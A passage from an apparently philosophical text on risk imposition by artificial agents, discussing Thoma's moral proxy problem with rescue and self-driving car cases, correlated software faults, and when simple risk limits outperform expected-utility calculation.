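The grouping of decisions matters even more when one designer controls thousands of machines. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) considers artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, that make decisions for people but can't bear moral responsibility. The *moral proxy problem* is that it is often unclear whom such an agent acts for. It might act for the user, who faces one decision at a time, or for the designer or regulator, who in effect makes the same decision many times.

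In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre run by an artificial agent can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

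Suppose a designer has to make 100 such choices at once, with independent risks. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks the designer would be unreasonably cautious to choose the certain rescues.

In the second case, a car approaches a person stumbling beside the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths, and so would a car programmed with a strict limit on the chance of killing more than one person. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%.

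People often turn down a single gamble but would accept a long series of the same gamble, a pattern that is hard to reconcile with expected utility. Thoma points out that a car's user can turn down the single gamble and its designer can accept the series without either being inconsistent, because they are different agents with different decisions to make. Sharing responsibility doesn't settle the matter, because the car needs one policy and someone still has to decide whether to choose it from the user's point of view or the designer's.

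Designers have reasons to take the user's side. Reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, so a liberal society might leave such choices to them, perhaps by letting each user adjust the machine's caution. A designer who doesn't know a user's attitude might do best to assume the most cautious reasonable one. Users are also closer to the harm, may have to live with the memory of it, and may feel responsible for a choice they would never have made. But following users' wishes will almost certainly lead to more deaths.

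Taking the designer's perspective avoids those deaths and fits the facts, since the designer does make the choice for every car. It also avoids blaming individual users for bad luck, because most cars will never meet such a situation. But it means that companies or governments take over decisions that people used to make for themselves. Thoma notes that developers usually build machines that maximise the expected value of their objectives and so already take this perspective, though few seem to have noticed.

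The people at risk may have the best claim to decide. If nobody knows whether they will be the person beside the road or a passenger in the other car, each has a lower chance of dying when cars change lanes. The same consideration favoured the riskier plan for the 1,000 drowning people. It is weaker when people know which group they belong to, for example if some walk everywhere and others always drive.

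Thoma's argument from large numbers also requires one option to be clearly better on average. If the rescue centre had only a 34% chance of saving the three people, going to the second accident would still save slightly more people on average, at 1.02 per rescue. But over 100 rescues, always choosing the second would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the first. That chance would fall to 1% only after about 27,000 rescues.

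The risks must also be independent, but machines that run the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that every car has the same fault, which makes changing lanes five times as dangerous as the designers think. The policy of changing lanes would then kill 240 people on average, which is still fewer than 300, but there would be a 5% chance of about 1,000 deaths. A cautious designer could reasonably hesitate over that risk, however many cars there were.

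### When a simple limit works better than calculation

Even if the best act is always the one with the highest expected utility, calculating expected utility need not be the best way to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a standard for right action from a decision procedure, and suggests asking which procedure would be best to adopt for many future choices. A simple limit can be the better procedure when the calculation is slow, biased or easy to manipulate.

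The simplest case is one where a limit saves time. Suppose the time a full calculation takes lowers an agent's utility by 0.5 per decision. In one decision out of 100, the calculation would correct a simple limit and raise utility by an average of 10. Its expected benefit is then only 0.1 per decision, so the agent should use the limit.

A biased agent can gain more from a limit. Suppose a manager who wants to go ahead always estimates the chance of harm at a fifth of its real value. In the standard example, a project with a real risk of 2% will seem to have a risk of 0.4%, so the manager will value it at 5.96 when it is really worth −10.2. A limit of 0.1% on the manager's estimates would block every project with a real risk above 0.5%. Some of those would be good projects, but with these payoffs none would be worth more than 4.95. If the firm knew the exact bias, it could multiply the estimates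 by five and calculate as usual. The limit is useful when the firm knows only that its managers tend to be too optimistic.

A limit can also protect an agent against people who know how it makes decisions. Suppose a contractor wants approval for the project with a 2% risk and says that success would be worth 25 instead of 10. An agent that maximises expected utility and believes the contractor will value the project at 4.5 and approve it. If the agent also had a 1% limit on risk, the contractor would have to understate the risk as well as exaggerate the benefits. The limit therefore works best when it applies to something that outsiders can measure, such as the load on a beam or the number of inspections.

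All of these arguments use expected utility to choose the limit, so defenders of expected-utility maximisation can accept them. Barrington's case for absolute constraints on AI systems was similar, since it relied on the chance that a system's goals are faulty. But a limit chosen this way works less well the more the agent's decisions differ from those the limit was meant for. Suppose a fire gives the people in a building a 5% chance of dying if they stay and a 2% chance if they leave. A rule against any act with a risk above 1% forbids both. The designer can add an exception for emergencies, but that gives a dishonest manager a reason to call things emergencies.
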